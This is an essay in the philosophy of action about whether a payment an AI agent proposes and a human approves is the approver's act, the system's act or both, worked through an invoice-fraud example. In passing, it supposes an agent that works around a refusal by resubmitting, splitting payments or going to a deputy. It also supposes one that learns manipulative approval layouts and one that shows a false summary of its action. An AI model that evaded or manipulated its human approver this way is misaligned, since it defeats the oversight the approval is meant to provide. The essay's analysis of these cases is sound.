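# Whose action is it when a human approves what an AI system proposes?

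## What is being asked when we ask whose action it was?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that can act as well as answer questions. It can edit files, run commands on a computer, send emails or pay bills. Because agents make mistakes, their makers often have them stop before an important step and wait for approval. The system proposes an action, a person (the approver) agrees to it, and the system executes it. Whether the action turns out well or badly, people may disagree about whose it was. The approver may have looked at the proposal for only two seconds, but the system would not have acted without approval.

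The question of whose action it was combines three others: who acted, whose judgement the outcome expresses, and who must answer for it. In ordinary life the answer to all three is usually the same person, as when someone decides to buy a car, signs the cheque and later has to explain the purchase. When a human approves what a machine proposes, the three questions can have different answers.

### Where people approve what systems propose

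*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the basic design, in which an agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a human, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. Its examples include OpenAI's Operator, which asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which let the user confirm a proposed action or take back control and change its details first.

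Approval of this kind is common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial use as of April 2026 and found that 15 prompted users to approve individual operations as the agent worked. In programming, the most familiar setting, a single request to reorganise an application's login code can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file the agent writes and each command it runs.

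This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", which in its narrow sense means that the system cannot carry out an action until a person authorises it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with a human "on the loop", who monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. With AI agents, the approver is often also the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same person is trying to get a job done and is supposed to guard against the tool that does it.

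Companies have also begun to remove human approval. Since August 2026, new sessions of the coding agent Claude Code on several plans start in a mode where an automated check reviews each action instead of the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. So the human approvals that remain may increasingly be the ones where it matters whose action it was.

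### Dana and the invoice

Accounts departments now use the same arrangement. SAP's *Autonomous Finance* page advertises an agent that processes payment requests from documents and emails and initiates payments. MyBusinessFuture reports that a payables agent in the business software Business Central reads incoming invoices and matches them to vendors, while approval remains manual.

Suppose Dana approves payments at a company with an agent like these. The agent proposes to pay a £48,000 invoice to a supplier whose bank details have just changed. Dana approves, the agent sends the money, and it goes to a fraudster who had posed as the supplier. This is an ordinary fraud, which investigators call business email compromise. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the criminals typically impersonate executives or trusted vendors. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses from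 business email compromise in 2025 at $3 billion.

What Dana did before she clicked can vary.

In version A, she opens the supplier's file, sees that the bank details are new, weighs the risk of fraud against the cost of paying late, and decides to pay. The forgery is good enough to deceive her.

In version B this is the sixtieth request of the hour. She has had about a minute for each and could open the file, but she clicks after two seconds.

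In version C, her employer requires her to clear 400 requests an hour, or one every nine seconds, and she cannot open the supplier's records.

In every version, the log records Dana's name, the time and "approved". But only version A contains a deliberate approval, which is one the approver gives after weighing the proposal on its merits, when she could have refused it. In B and C Dana is a rubber stamp. She approves without weighing the proposal, so she would very probably approve a bad one too, and she did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent as more autonomous than its configuration indicates when approval of its proposals is a formality.

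Two psychological terms help describe what may have gone wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies of aviation and monitoring tasks in which users missed problems that an automated system had failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests for approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve prompt after prompt to keep an agent going and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts.

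Automation bias and fatigue can occur separately. Automation bias could affect Dana on the first invoice of the morning, if she noticed something odd about the new account but deferred to the agent's recommendation. Fatigue requires repetition and is the natural explanation of version B. Version C requires neither, since even a fresh and suspicious Dana would have nothing to check the invoice against. Programmers face a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 31 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files to uninformative approvals, where the prompt showed a command but not its effects. A user who approves a routine-looking command to run a script also approves whatever code the script contains.

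### One event under several descriptions

When someone has plainly done something but it is unclear what, philosophers of action can use the idea of an action under a description. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe imagined a man moving his arm up and down on a pump handle. In doing so, he is pumping water, replenishing a house's supply and poisoning the people who live there. He may also be casting a funny shadow on the rock behind him. All of this is one action, and it can be intentional under some of these descriptions and not under others.

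Anscombe sorted the descriptions by asking "Why are you doing that?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* explains that the reply "I didn't know I was doing that" shows that the action was not intentional under the description in the question. A reply that gives a purpose shows that it was. So does "No reason", because someone who says this accepts that she was doing the thing, only without a further aim.

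Ask Dana why she sent £48,000 to a fraudster and in every version she can reply that she did not know she was doing so. Ask why she clicked "approve" and in every version she has an answer, even if in version B it is only that she wanted to get through the queue. The descriptions in between are harder. In version A she released £48,000 to a new bank account intentionally, and can say why. In version B she may not have taken in either the sum or the account. (She did not "pay the supplier" in any version, since the supplier never got the money. In version A this is what she was trying to do.)

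Donald Davidson, the other main figure in the field, gave the example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry sets out Davidson's view that these are three descriptions of a single bodily movement, which counts as an action because it is intentional under at least one of them. Joel Feinberg coined the term "accordion effect" for the way we can describe a person's act broadly enough to include what it caused, or narrowly as the movement of a finger. "We never do more than move our bodies," Davidson wrote, and "the rest is up to nature". In Dana's case the rest was up to a program that had also picked the invoice, and it is not obvious that the description of Dana's act can be extended as easily to include what followed.

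### Causes that run the wrong way

What makes a movement an intentional action in the first place? The most widely held answer is the causal theory of action. In a standard formulation:

*A person's behaviour is an intentional action if and only if mental states that give her a reason for it cause it in the right way.*

For Davidson, the relevant states were a desire for some end and a belief that the action would serve it. Later versions usually add an intention. The theory has to mention causes because people often have reasons they do not act on. Larry goes to the barber for a haircut. He also likes cream soda and knows the barber sells it, so he has a second good reason to go, but it is not why he goes. Dana in version B is in a similar position. She wants the company to pay its suppliers and believes that most invoices in the queue are genuine, which would make sense of her click. But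 her wish to get rid of the prompt may have caused the click instead.

The words "in the right way" are needed to exclude cases like Davidson's best-known counterexample. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that he could be if he loosened his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he did not drop the man intentionally. In a deviant causal chain like this one, an intention or desire causes the result it was aimed at, but by a route that stops the result from counting as something done intentionally.

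To repair the causal theory, some of its defenders require that the behaviour be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's hands would have slipped in the same way if the rope had been stickier, whereas someone letting go on purpose would have adjusted. Others, following Harry Frankfurt, require that the agent guide the movement as it happens. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, finds some of the repairs promising but thinks that none has won general acceptance. Followers of Anscombe avoid the difficulty by starting from the special knowledge that people have of what they are doing without observing themselves. Paul argues that this approach has its own deviance problem.

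The causal chains most relevant to approvals are those that pass through another person. In *Deviant Causation and the Law*, Bernstein describes an assassin who shoots at a victim and misses. The shot wakes a second assassin, sent independently by a different agency, who then kills the victim. The first assassin wanted this death, acted to bring it about, and caused it, because the second would otherwise have stayed asleep. Bernstein holds that the first is guilty of an attempt but not of the completed killing, though she argues that the law's standard tests do not easily produce that result.

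John Bishop calls such chains "heteromesial", from the Greek for "other" and "middle". Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* quotes his description of them as running "from intention to matching behavior through the intentional actions of a second agent". In Christopher Peacocke's example, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and decides to produce in him the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body does what he meant it to do, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist.

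Philosophers disagree about how far the lesson extends. Myles Brand held that every heteromesial chain defeats the first agent's claim to have acted, while Bishop allowed exceptions. Exceptions seem hard to avoid once we look beyond a person's control of his own body. The fraudster's plan ran through Dana's click, yet nobody would deny that he stole the money. Buckareff adds that the go-between need not be an agent. In his view, a device programmed to carry out the first person's intentions only when they suit its designer would undermine that person's agency just as much, because it works as the designer's proxy.

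Dana's payment goes through an intermediary whether we trace it from her decision or from the agent's proposal. In the first case the intermediary is the software that executes the transfer, and in the second it is Dana.

### Responsible in which sense?

Even if we knew who acted, we would still not know whether to blame Dana, or whether the payment shows anything about her. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, draws on the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker to separate three senses of responsibility, each with its own question.

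Attributability concerns whose decision it was. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses her own values and judgement, as a lenient sentence expresses a judge's leniency. Answerability concerns who can explain and justify what happened when asked. Accountability concerns who may fairly face blame, sanctions or liability, and it normally requires that the person knew what she was doing and had control over it.

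These questions can have different answers. A manager may take the blame for a decision that an employee made. Someone who relied on an opaque AI system may be unable to justify the result and still deserve blame for relying on the system. Zeiser is mainly concerned with attributability. He thinks a decision-maker can lose it by following recommendations that rest on values she has never endorsed, and he calls this an attributability gap.

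In version A the approval is attributable to Dana because it shows how she balances caution against prompt payment. She can also answer for it by pointing to what she found in the file. But it would be harsh to blame her for missing a forgery that passed a proper check. In version B the choice of this payee expresses no judgement of hers, because she made none, and if her manager asks why she thought the new account was genuine, she has no answer. Yet it seems fair to blame her, since she had the time and the means to look. In version C she again has no reasons to give for the payment, but the obvious target for blame is whoever set the quota and locked the records. One might still hold it against her that she signed off on checks she knew she could not make.

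Not everyone accepts that there are three kinds of responsibility. Shoemaker (2011) argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that our moral practices need all three, and that T. M. Scanlon's influential theory conflates the first two and neglects the third. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same main title, defended a unified account in which being responsible for something means being open to demands to justify it. They disagree about what responsibility fundamentally is, but even on Smith's view, one can ask separately whether Dana's click reflected her judgement, what she could say in its defence, and whether her employer may dismiss her for it.

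### Three candidate answers

The first possible answer to who acted is that the payment was Dana's act, because no money would have moved without her approval and the agent was her instrument, much as the pump was the poisoner's.

A second answer is that the action was the system's. The system chose the invoice, the account and the sum, and then sent the money, while Dana only failed to stop it. This answer is right only if software can act in a stronger sense than a fire does when it burns a log.

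The act may also have belonged to both Dana and the agent. They may have done one thing together, or each may have done something separate, with the payment as the combined result.

Each of these answers depends on how the action is described. Only Dana approved the payment, and only the software executed the transfer. The dispute is over who sent £48,000 to the wrong account, and the answer may differ across the three versions.

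## Does approving a proposal make the outcome the approver's own act?

In version A, where Dana reads the file, considers the risk and decides to pay, there is a good case that she sent the £48,000 herself. Nobody would doubt it if she had typed the account number into the bank's website and pressed "send", and it is hard to see why software doing the typing should matter. But the case depends on how far a person's act extends beyond the movement of her hand, and on what can stop it from extending further.

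### From a click to a payment

In Feinberg's example of the accordion effect, Peter opens a door, which startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul, or that he killed him. Davidson's *Agency* (1971) gives the general rule that "an agent causes what his actions cause". Once a person has done one thing on purpose, we can also describe what he did by each of its consequences. The rule holds only for agents. When Jones hits a ball through a window, we say that Jones broke the window, not that his bat did.

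In the same way, Dana moves her finger, clicks a button, approves a payment, pays £48,000 into a new account and enriches a fraudster. She does not do all of this intentionally, but for Davidson an act is hers as long as she did it intentionally under some description. If a man empties his cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea when it holds coffee, then spilling the coffee is his action, though not an intentional one. It would not be his action if someone had jogged his hand. Likewise, a naval officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck* believing it is the *Tirpitz* has sunk the *Bismarck*. Dana pays a fraudster believing he is the supplier, so by the same reasoning paying the fraudster is her action. Davidson points out that making this kind of mistake requires doing something else on purpose, just as misreading a sign requires reading it.

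Dana only moved a finger, but on Davidson's account the payment can still be her act. He gives the example of a queen who kills the king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, so her killing the king is that movement, described by its result. Dana's paying would likewise be over when she clicks, even if the money does not leave until midnight. Some philosophers find this hard to accept and treat the payment as a larger action that includes the click, or as a further action that the click generates. The choice between these views matters little here, because on all of them the payment is Dana's act unless something between the click and the payment makes it no longer hers.

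### When someone else acts in between

Another person's free act is the usual candidate for what stops an outcome from counting as someone's own act. Suppose Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith intentionally shoots him. Davidson says in a footnote that we certainly would not conclude that Jones shot Clifford, but that we may or may not say Jones killed him.

Part of the explanation is linguistic. *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner, 2013) discusses Michael Bratman's observation that Feinberg's version of the effect needs a specific verb for bringing about the result, as "kill" is the verb for causing death. Often no such verb fits when the result comes about through another person's action. If I cause you to move your finger, for example, I have not moved your finger. "Pay" can still fit, because a tenant who tells a bank clerk to transfer the rent has paid the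 rent, although the clerk could have refused. "Write" fits less easily, since someone who approves an email that an AI system drafted has sent it but has not written it. A payment is therefore a favourable example for anyone who thinks that the act is the approver's.

The deeper explanation concerns control. In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) imagines that Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone. Omar freely decides to kill him, and does. Anglo-American criminal law treats Omar's free choice as breaking the link between Stringer and the death. Fred Dretske and Marius Usher give a causal reason to think that Stringer did not kill Mouzone. Stringer's influence is fragile, because Omar has many other concerns and might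 have gone home if he had seen a police car outside. The path of a fired bullet does not depend on such things.

Blomberg thinks Stringer can be as much to blame as if he had pulled the trigger. But he allows that Stringer may not have *killed* Mouzone, because who did something and who is morally responsible for it are separate questions.

By Dretske and Usher's standard, an AI system that simply executes what Dana approved does not interrupt her act, because her click leads to the payment across a wide range of circumstances. Blomberg notes that orders and agreements can make even free human intermediaries dependable. Software built to carry out confirmed payments should be at least as dependable as a clerk. But if the system can postpone the payment, renegotiate the sum or switch to another account after the click, based on what it finds, then the outcome depends on those later choices,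 much as Mouzone's death depended on Omar's.

Buckareff uses a slightly different criterion. He thinks an intermediary undermines a person's agency if it steers towards an outcome that it, or its designer, intends. He imagines a man with brain damage who can make decisions only with the help of an implanted device. The causal chain runs through the device, but the man still decides, because the device performs the function of the tissue it replaced. Buckareff thinks even human helpers could take the device's place if they had pledged to further the man's goals regardless of their own wishes, though they would then share responsibility with him.

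These examples concern the link between a person's intention and her own mind or body, and nobody is interfering with Dana's mind or her finger. The system acts only after she clicks, and we tolerate much more interference at that stage. A bank can block any payment, yet we still say that its customers pay their bills. But Buckareff's contrast is also useful for systems that carry out what a person approves. A program that sends the approved sum to the approved account serves Dana's purpose. If it also routed the money through whichever bank paid its maker a commission, the payment might still be Dana's act, but the choice of bank would not be hers in any interesting sense.

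### What the approver has to intend

An unbroken chain is still not enough to make the payment *intentional*. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson discusses Daniel Bennett's example of a man who shoots at an enemy and misses badly, but the noise panics some wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man wanted this death and caused it, yet he does not seem to have killed his enemy intentionally. David Armstrong's solution was to require that events follow, at least roughly, the course the person had reasoned they would take. In this case, pulling the trigger would have to fire the gun, and the bullet would have to kill the enemy.

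An approval could go wrong in the same way. Suppose Dana's click crashes the payments software, which restarts and pays every invoice in the queue, including the one she approved. The right sum reaches the right account because she clicked, but she did not intentionally pay that invoice, since the software would have paid whatever was in the queue. So for the payment to be her intentional act, her intention has to represent it closely enough, and the system has to make the payment *because* it is the one she approved.

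How closely events must follow the plan remains unclear. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes an analysis by Alfred Mele and Paul Moser. Unless the person is exercising a reliable skill, they require that the actual process not "diverge significantly" from the one her evidence led her to expect. They also require that her method be a dependable way of getting the result. Di Nucci thinks the analysis still fails in some deviant cases, and "significantly" is vague in any case. Bernstein finds that the law doesn't settle how close the match must be either, but she distinguishes two ways events can depart from a plan. The result may come about by a different process, as with the pigs, or the result itself may be different, as when a woman chokes on the toothpaste that someone was using to poison her slowly.

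In the first case, the screen shows the supplier's name, the sum and the new account number, and the system sends that sum to that account. Dana knew which payment she was approving, so she has intentionally paid £48,000 into the new account, even though she is wrong about who controls it. She didn't need to know every step. Davidson says that a man who raises his arm intends to do whatever is needed to make it go up, even if he can't name a single muscle. Similarly, Dana can intend whatever database entries and messages to the bank the payment requires. She can also make the payment intentionally without being able to see whether it has gone through, just as a man writing with ten sheets of carbon paper may be making ten copies intentionally while knowing only that he is trying to.

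Suppose the bank caps transfers at £25,000, so the system sends two of £24,000, the second on the following morning. The supplier receives the sum Dana approved by a slightly different route from the one she expected, but she still paid it intentionally. Whether a deviation is small, however, depends on her reasons for approving the payment. Suppose she approved it only because the company's fraud team reviews every transfer above £40,000. Splitting the payment would then have removed the check she was relying on, and it is no longer clear that this was the payment she decided to make. The same applies to approving "whatever is needed". If the system could make the payment only by deleting three years of the supplier's records, the fact that the deletion was necessary would not mean Dana intended it.

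The hardest case is a false summary. The screen shows "Pay £48,000 to supplier's existing account", but the system sends the money to the new one. Davidson gives a parallel in another essay, *Intending*. A man who wants to go to London, England, boards an aeroplane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. He intentionally boards the plane marked "London" but does not intentionally board a plane to Ontario. Similarly, Dana intentionally approves the item on her screen but does not intentionally pay the new account.

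Davidson's standard suggests that Dana did pay the new account, but that standard seems too broad for her case. In his example, an officer presses a button to order a cup of tea and thereby fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, and Davidson counts the sinking as something the officer did. If a steward had secretly connected the tea button to the torpedo tube, it would be more natural to say that the steward sank the ship, using the officer's finger to do it. Dana is in a similar position when the same system writes the summary and makes the payment, and the two do not match, even if nothing in the system amounts to an intention to deceive her.

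An approver who relies on a false summary has not deliberately approved what the system then did, because she was deliberating, however carefully, about a different payment. She would have deliberately approved it if she had instead been misled by a forged letter from the supplier, as in version A.

### Standing ready to intervene

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the person guides it *while it occurs*, and that it is a mistake to look for what makes it an action in what came before. Di Nucci wants to revive this account as an alternative to the causal theory. Guidance means, roughly, that the person would adjust the movement if something threatened to throw it off course, though she may never have to. Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he doesn't intervene.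 He is still guiding the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively.

This is an attractive model for approval. A good approver also does very little when things are going well, and her contribution is mostly what she would have done if they weren't. If Dana would have refused a suspicious payment, perhaps she guides the payments she lets through.

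But being able to refuse once, before anything happens, is not really guidance in Frankfurt's sense. The driver can steer or stop the car at any point on the way down. Dana is more like someone who inspects a cart at the top of a hill and then lets it go, because she can say no beforehand but can't adjust anything after she clicks.

Dana still made the payment. Someone who posts a letter also has no control over it once it is in the box, but he has still posted it. Blomberg makes the same point about a gunman, who cannot control the immediate effects of pulling the trigger, and uses Daniel Dennett's phrase "local fatalism" for this lack of control. Frankfurt was mainly trying to explain what makes a bodily movement an action, and Dana does guide her finger. What happens later can be her doing because she knowingly set it off, even if she does not guide it.

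Guidance matters more when the execution is long. Suppose Dana approves a plan for the system to settle forty suppliers' accounts over an afternoon. Her one click covers many steps she has not seen. If she can watch the payments go out, can halt or change them, and would do so if something looked wrong, she is much closer to the coasting driver. Being able to edit the proposal before approving it, as Bedrock Agents allows, also gives her some control, but only before the payments start.

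Even constant readiness to intervene does not always make an act one's own, though. A driving instructor with dual controls is ready and well placed to intervene, but as long as the lesson goes smoothly, the pupil is driving. Frankfurt can accommodate this because he distinguishes purposive movements that a person guides from those guided by some mechanism that is not the person. Readiness is enough to make the coasting driver the one who is driving, because gravity has no goal, but it is not enough for the instructor, because the pupil is pursuing one. An AI system that works out for itself how to reach a goal is more like the pupil than like gravity. So the case for saying that Dana made the payment in version A should rest mainly on her having decided to make it and set it going, and only secondarily on her power to stop it.

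### Approving, advising, consenting and failing to stop

Suppose the accounts system paid every invoice automatically unless Dana objected within 24 hours, and she let the time run out. The system would have paid without her doing anything. Blomberg gives a similar example of a bodyguard, Lamar, who falls asleep at his post while someone kills Mouzone. The death is Lamar's fault, but he did not kill anyone.

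Dana might, however, let the deadline pass on purpose, having studied the invoice and decided that it should be paid. Intentional omissions can be exercises of agency too, and Buckareff includes them in his definition. The difference between her omission and approval is then fairly small, but it matters in practice because nobody reading the log could tell whether she chose not to respond or was off sick. Requiring her approval at least guarantees that she did something, even if she only clicked a button.

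Causing the payment is too little to count as approving it. A technician who restarts a stalled server may cause the money to go out, in the sense that it would not have gone otherwise, without knowing that there was an invoice. Advising is also different. A colleague who tells Dana that the new account looks genuine may influence her decisively, but the colleague leaves it to Dana whether to pay. (Stringer, too, only gave Omar information, though with worse motives.)

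Consent is the act hardest to tell apart from approval. A patient who consents to an operation makes it permissible for the surgeon to operate but does not perform the operation. Dana's yes might seem to work the same way, in that she permits the payment and the system makes it.

If Dana approves the invoice and no money goes out, she has tried to pay a supplier and failed, whereas a patient who consents to an operation that the surgeon then cancels may be disappointed but hasn't failed at anything. This suggests that Dana's approval was closer to the instruction "pay this" than to the permission "you may pay this".

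Not all approvals pass the test. Many AI products phrase their prompts as requests for permission, asking whether the system may run a command or open a folder. The phrasing does not settle much. A programmer who has asked a coding agent to fix a fault, and then allows it to run the tests, is using the tests for her own purpose, and if they never run then her own project has stalled. But if the same agent asks to send usage data to its maker and she agrees, she has merely consented to something that serves someone else. If the data never arrives, nothing she was trying to do has failed. So two clicks on identical buttons may differ in whether they make what follows the approver's act. (A yes may also bind the person or the company by convention, as a signature does, but that would not depend on whether she was pursuing the end herself.)

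### Carrying out someone else's plan

One could object that the act isn't Dana's because she only agreed to a plan made by someone or something else. The system found the invoice, filled in the account and the sum, and determined when to request her approval.

This does not seem to me a strong objection as it stands.

People often act on plans they did not devise. A cook who follows a recipe makes the soup, and a surgeon who uses a colleague's technique performs the operation. The theories of action do not require authorship either. For Davidson, it makes no difference where a person got the belief and desire that lead her to act. Mele and Moser require that she follow a plan "of hers", but a plan can become hers when she forms the intention to carry it out. In Omar's case, which is extreme, both the idea of the killing and the reason for it came from Stringer, but Omar still killed Mouzone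 freely and can be fully to blame.

Adopting a proposal in this way has limits. Blomberg holds a person responsible only if she did not acquire her motives through manipulation that bypassed her reasoning. A proposal that Dana can inspect and reject does not bypass her reasoning, but a system might if it had learned which layouts get people to click "approve" regardless of the content. She also has to understand the plan well enough to make it her aim. If she reads only a one-line summary, she adopts little beyond what it describes and the routine steps needed to carry it out.

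A stronger version of the objection is that Dana had less choice than the cook. The cook picked the recipe from a book, whereas Dana could only approve or reject one proposal. She decided to pay the invoice, but she may never have considered paying half of it now, or holding it until she had phoned the supplier on a number she already trusted, because the screen did not offer those options. The payment is still her act, just as a diner at a restaurant with a set menu still orders dinner. But the lack of options limits how much of her own judgement the payment expresses, and she had no part in selecting the decision put to her.

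## Could it be the AI system's act, or the act of both?

Dana did not help choose the decision put to her, which suggests describing the payment from the system's side. Suppose the accounts system's goal is to pay every invoice by its due date. Its plan for this one is to match the invoice to the supplier, fill in the account, obtain an approval and send the money. Dana's click is then one step in a plan that was under way before she saw the screen, and she is the intermediary.

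### The approver as intermediary

Some systems can affect the world only through a person. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes smart glasses that guide the wearer through a task. The wearer does the physical work, and the software adapts its guidance to the results. The accounts system depends on Dana much less, since it can do everything except give approval.

In version A, Dana decides independently, which counts against calling the payment the system's act. It is up to her whether £48,000 leaves the company, just as it was up to Peacocke's neurophysiologist whether the man's body moved. This holds even if her goal differs from the system's. In one of Buckareff's examples, Maria intends to donate to Oxfam, while a neuroscientist called Mary intends only that Maria donate to some famine charity, and intervenes to make sure she does. Mary's intervention undermines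 Maria's agency even though their intentions differ.

This comparison fits the system better than it fits Dana. Nobody interferes with Dana's finger, but the approval prompt comes between the system's selecting a command and running it. In software, that is about the closest thing to the gap between deciding to move and moving. Without her, the system has completed only the proposal.

Now suppose Dana has approved the system's last 2,000 proposals, and it emails the supplier to say the money is on its way before she has clicked to approve the payment. The system plans on her approval much as it plans on a reply from the bank's server. Dretske and Usher denied that Stringer killed Mouzone because his influence on Omar was fragile, but the system's influence on Dana is no longer fragile.

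But whose act it is also depends on why the approver is predictable. Bishop thought the neurophysiologist would still be in charge if he adopted a general policy of matching the man's intentions. A careful Dana is predictable because she can be counted on to approve an invoice with the right paperwork, but the system still has to produce a proposal that survives her check. If she approves whatever appears, she approves bad proposals as well as good ones, and the payment reaches the bank exactly as the system composed it. The case for calling the payment the system's act is then much stronger, provided that the system can act at all.

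### What a system needs in order to act

Computer scientists usually ask for little. For van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, agents perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt how they act. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that come in degrees:

- representing the environment and the available behaviours
- pursuing goals
- assigning expected values to behaviours
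- selecting and initiating one
- planning
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this more or less independently

A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a few of these capacities. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva is a limited kind of agent, unlike a grain of sand in the same current. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, also describes agency as a profile with several dimensions, including the ability to affect the world directly. Requiring approval reduces that ability but may not change how the system plans.

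On this minimal view, a refusal is more informative than an approval about what the system is aiming at. If Dana rejects the payment and the system moves on to the next invoice, it was aiming at most to produce a proposal. If it instead resubmits the request with the supplier's letter attached, then proposes two smaller payments, then sends the request to Dana's deputy, it is now steering towards the payment and trying to get round Dana.

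Philosophers have generally required more of an agent than AI researchers have. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a tension between philosophy and AI research, because AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) applies the causal theory of action to language models, which would therefore need beliefs and intentions of their own in order to act. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* proposes keeping the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes a further requirement from Michael Bratman's theory of planning, that an agent's intentions cohere with each other and with its beliefs, and last long enough to organise its later actions.

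To meet such a demanding standard, the accounts system would have to intend the payment, understand what a supplier and a debt are, and be able to answer for its choice. Understanding is hard to establish. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's argument that a language model's words refer to things because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and the world. It objects that this would not show that the model does the mapping intentionally, and it finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or the kinds of agency that people attribute to them. So the words "pay this supplier" could refer to the supplier even if the system means nothing by them.

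Answerability is no easier to establish. The system will give a reason when asked Anscombe's question, "Why are you doing that?" But the reason is evidence of answerability only if it reports what actually led to the proposal, and a model trained to write plausible text might give the same reason even if something else led to it.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) takes a position in between. It sets three conditions for free will: the system acts on goals and representations, it has alternatives to choose from, and those goals and representations make the difference to its actions. The last condition requires that the system would not have acted as it did without the relevant state, and that with that state it would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. Engineers could test this on the accounts system by changing whether it represents an invoice as due and checking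 whether it still proposes payment. The system may also have alternatives, such as holding or querying the invoice.

List does not try to settle whether any current system qualifies as an agent. He counts it as evidence of agency if we can explain a system well by its goals and beliefs, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The agent would be the whole system, which would include both the model and what van Duijn and colleagues call the "harness", the code that calls the model and runs its tools. In Dana's company, the model may pick the account while the harness handles the transfer.

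A system that works around refusals clearly acts in the minimal sense, and it may well meet List's conditions. It is much less likely to meet the demanding conditions.

### Can a proposal be ruthless?

Someone who doubts that AI systems understand anything might still accept that they can behave ruthlessly. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some AI systems can be to blame in the attributability sense. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane and runs him over, because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal and information, does the same. If Travis's conduct shows that he is ruthless, Tesber's seems to show that it is ruthless too.

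The argument relies on a principle of Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's. Someone is blameworthy for what she does if the explanation is that she desires something bad for its own sake, or that she lacks such a desire for something good. Tesber therefore has to be capable of desires in the first place, and Altehenger and colleagues go through four theories of what desires are:

- **Dispositions to act.** To want something is to be disposed to do whatever one represents as bringing it about. Tesber is disposed in this way towards profit.
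- **States with a function.** A desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, and a designer can give a state that function.
- **Reward.** To want people to smile at you is to have a learning system in which representing a smile makes a positive learning signal more likely. Many AI systems learn like this.
- **Feelings.** A desire is a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure. Here they think that the question is open.

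The absence of the desire must also explain what Tesber did. An absence can explain an outcome only if the missing thing was a realistic possibility. Crops can fail because the rains did not come, but not because aliens neglected to bring eternal life to Earth, even if eternal life would have saved them. An engineer could easily have given Tesber a desire to avoid killing people, and Tesber would then have stopped. Biology makes it much harder for a dog or a toddler to have such a desire, so the argument does not imply that they are blameworthy too.

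Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots are like manipulated people, because engineers gave the robots their goals. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless even if neuroscientists had made him so. His history might make it unfair to punish him, but they are not arguing that anyone should punish Tesber.

This is a good reply as far as attributability goes, but the step about realistic possibilities is less convincing. The argument is that Tesber is to blame and the dog is not because somebody could easily have made Tesber different, but that looks like a reason to blame that person instead. It is also hard to tell what a trained system wants. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* points out that a system trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal.

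If the argument is sound, it applies to proposals as well as to completed acts. Suppose the accounts system proposes the new account because it gives weight to paying on time and none to the risk of fraud. The proposal shows this indifference whether or not Dana approves it, though her approval does affect whether anyone loses money.

### If the system is only a tool

*Human Goals Are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) draws on the philosophy of action to argue the opposing view, that AI systems have agency only through human goals. If so, the accounts system is in effect an elaborate cheque printer. The payment may be Dana's act, but the selection of the account is no more an act than a misprint is. In version B, where Dana may not have noticed the account, this would mean that nobody selected it.

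Chai and Railton accept that humans still specify most AI systems' final goals, so those systems can choose only their sub-goals and plans. But an accounts clerk also works towards goals that her employer set, and she still acts. Chai and Railton make a similar comparison with corporations, which they regard as artificial agents that can pursue goals and follow or violate norms.

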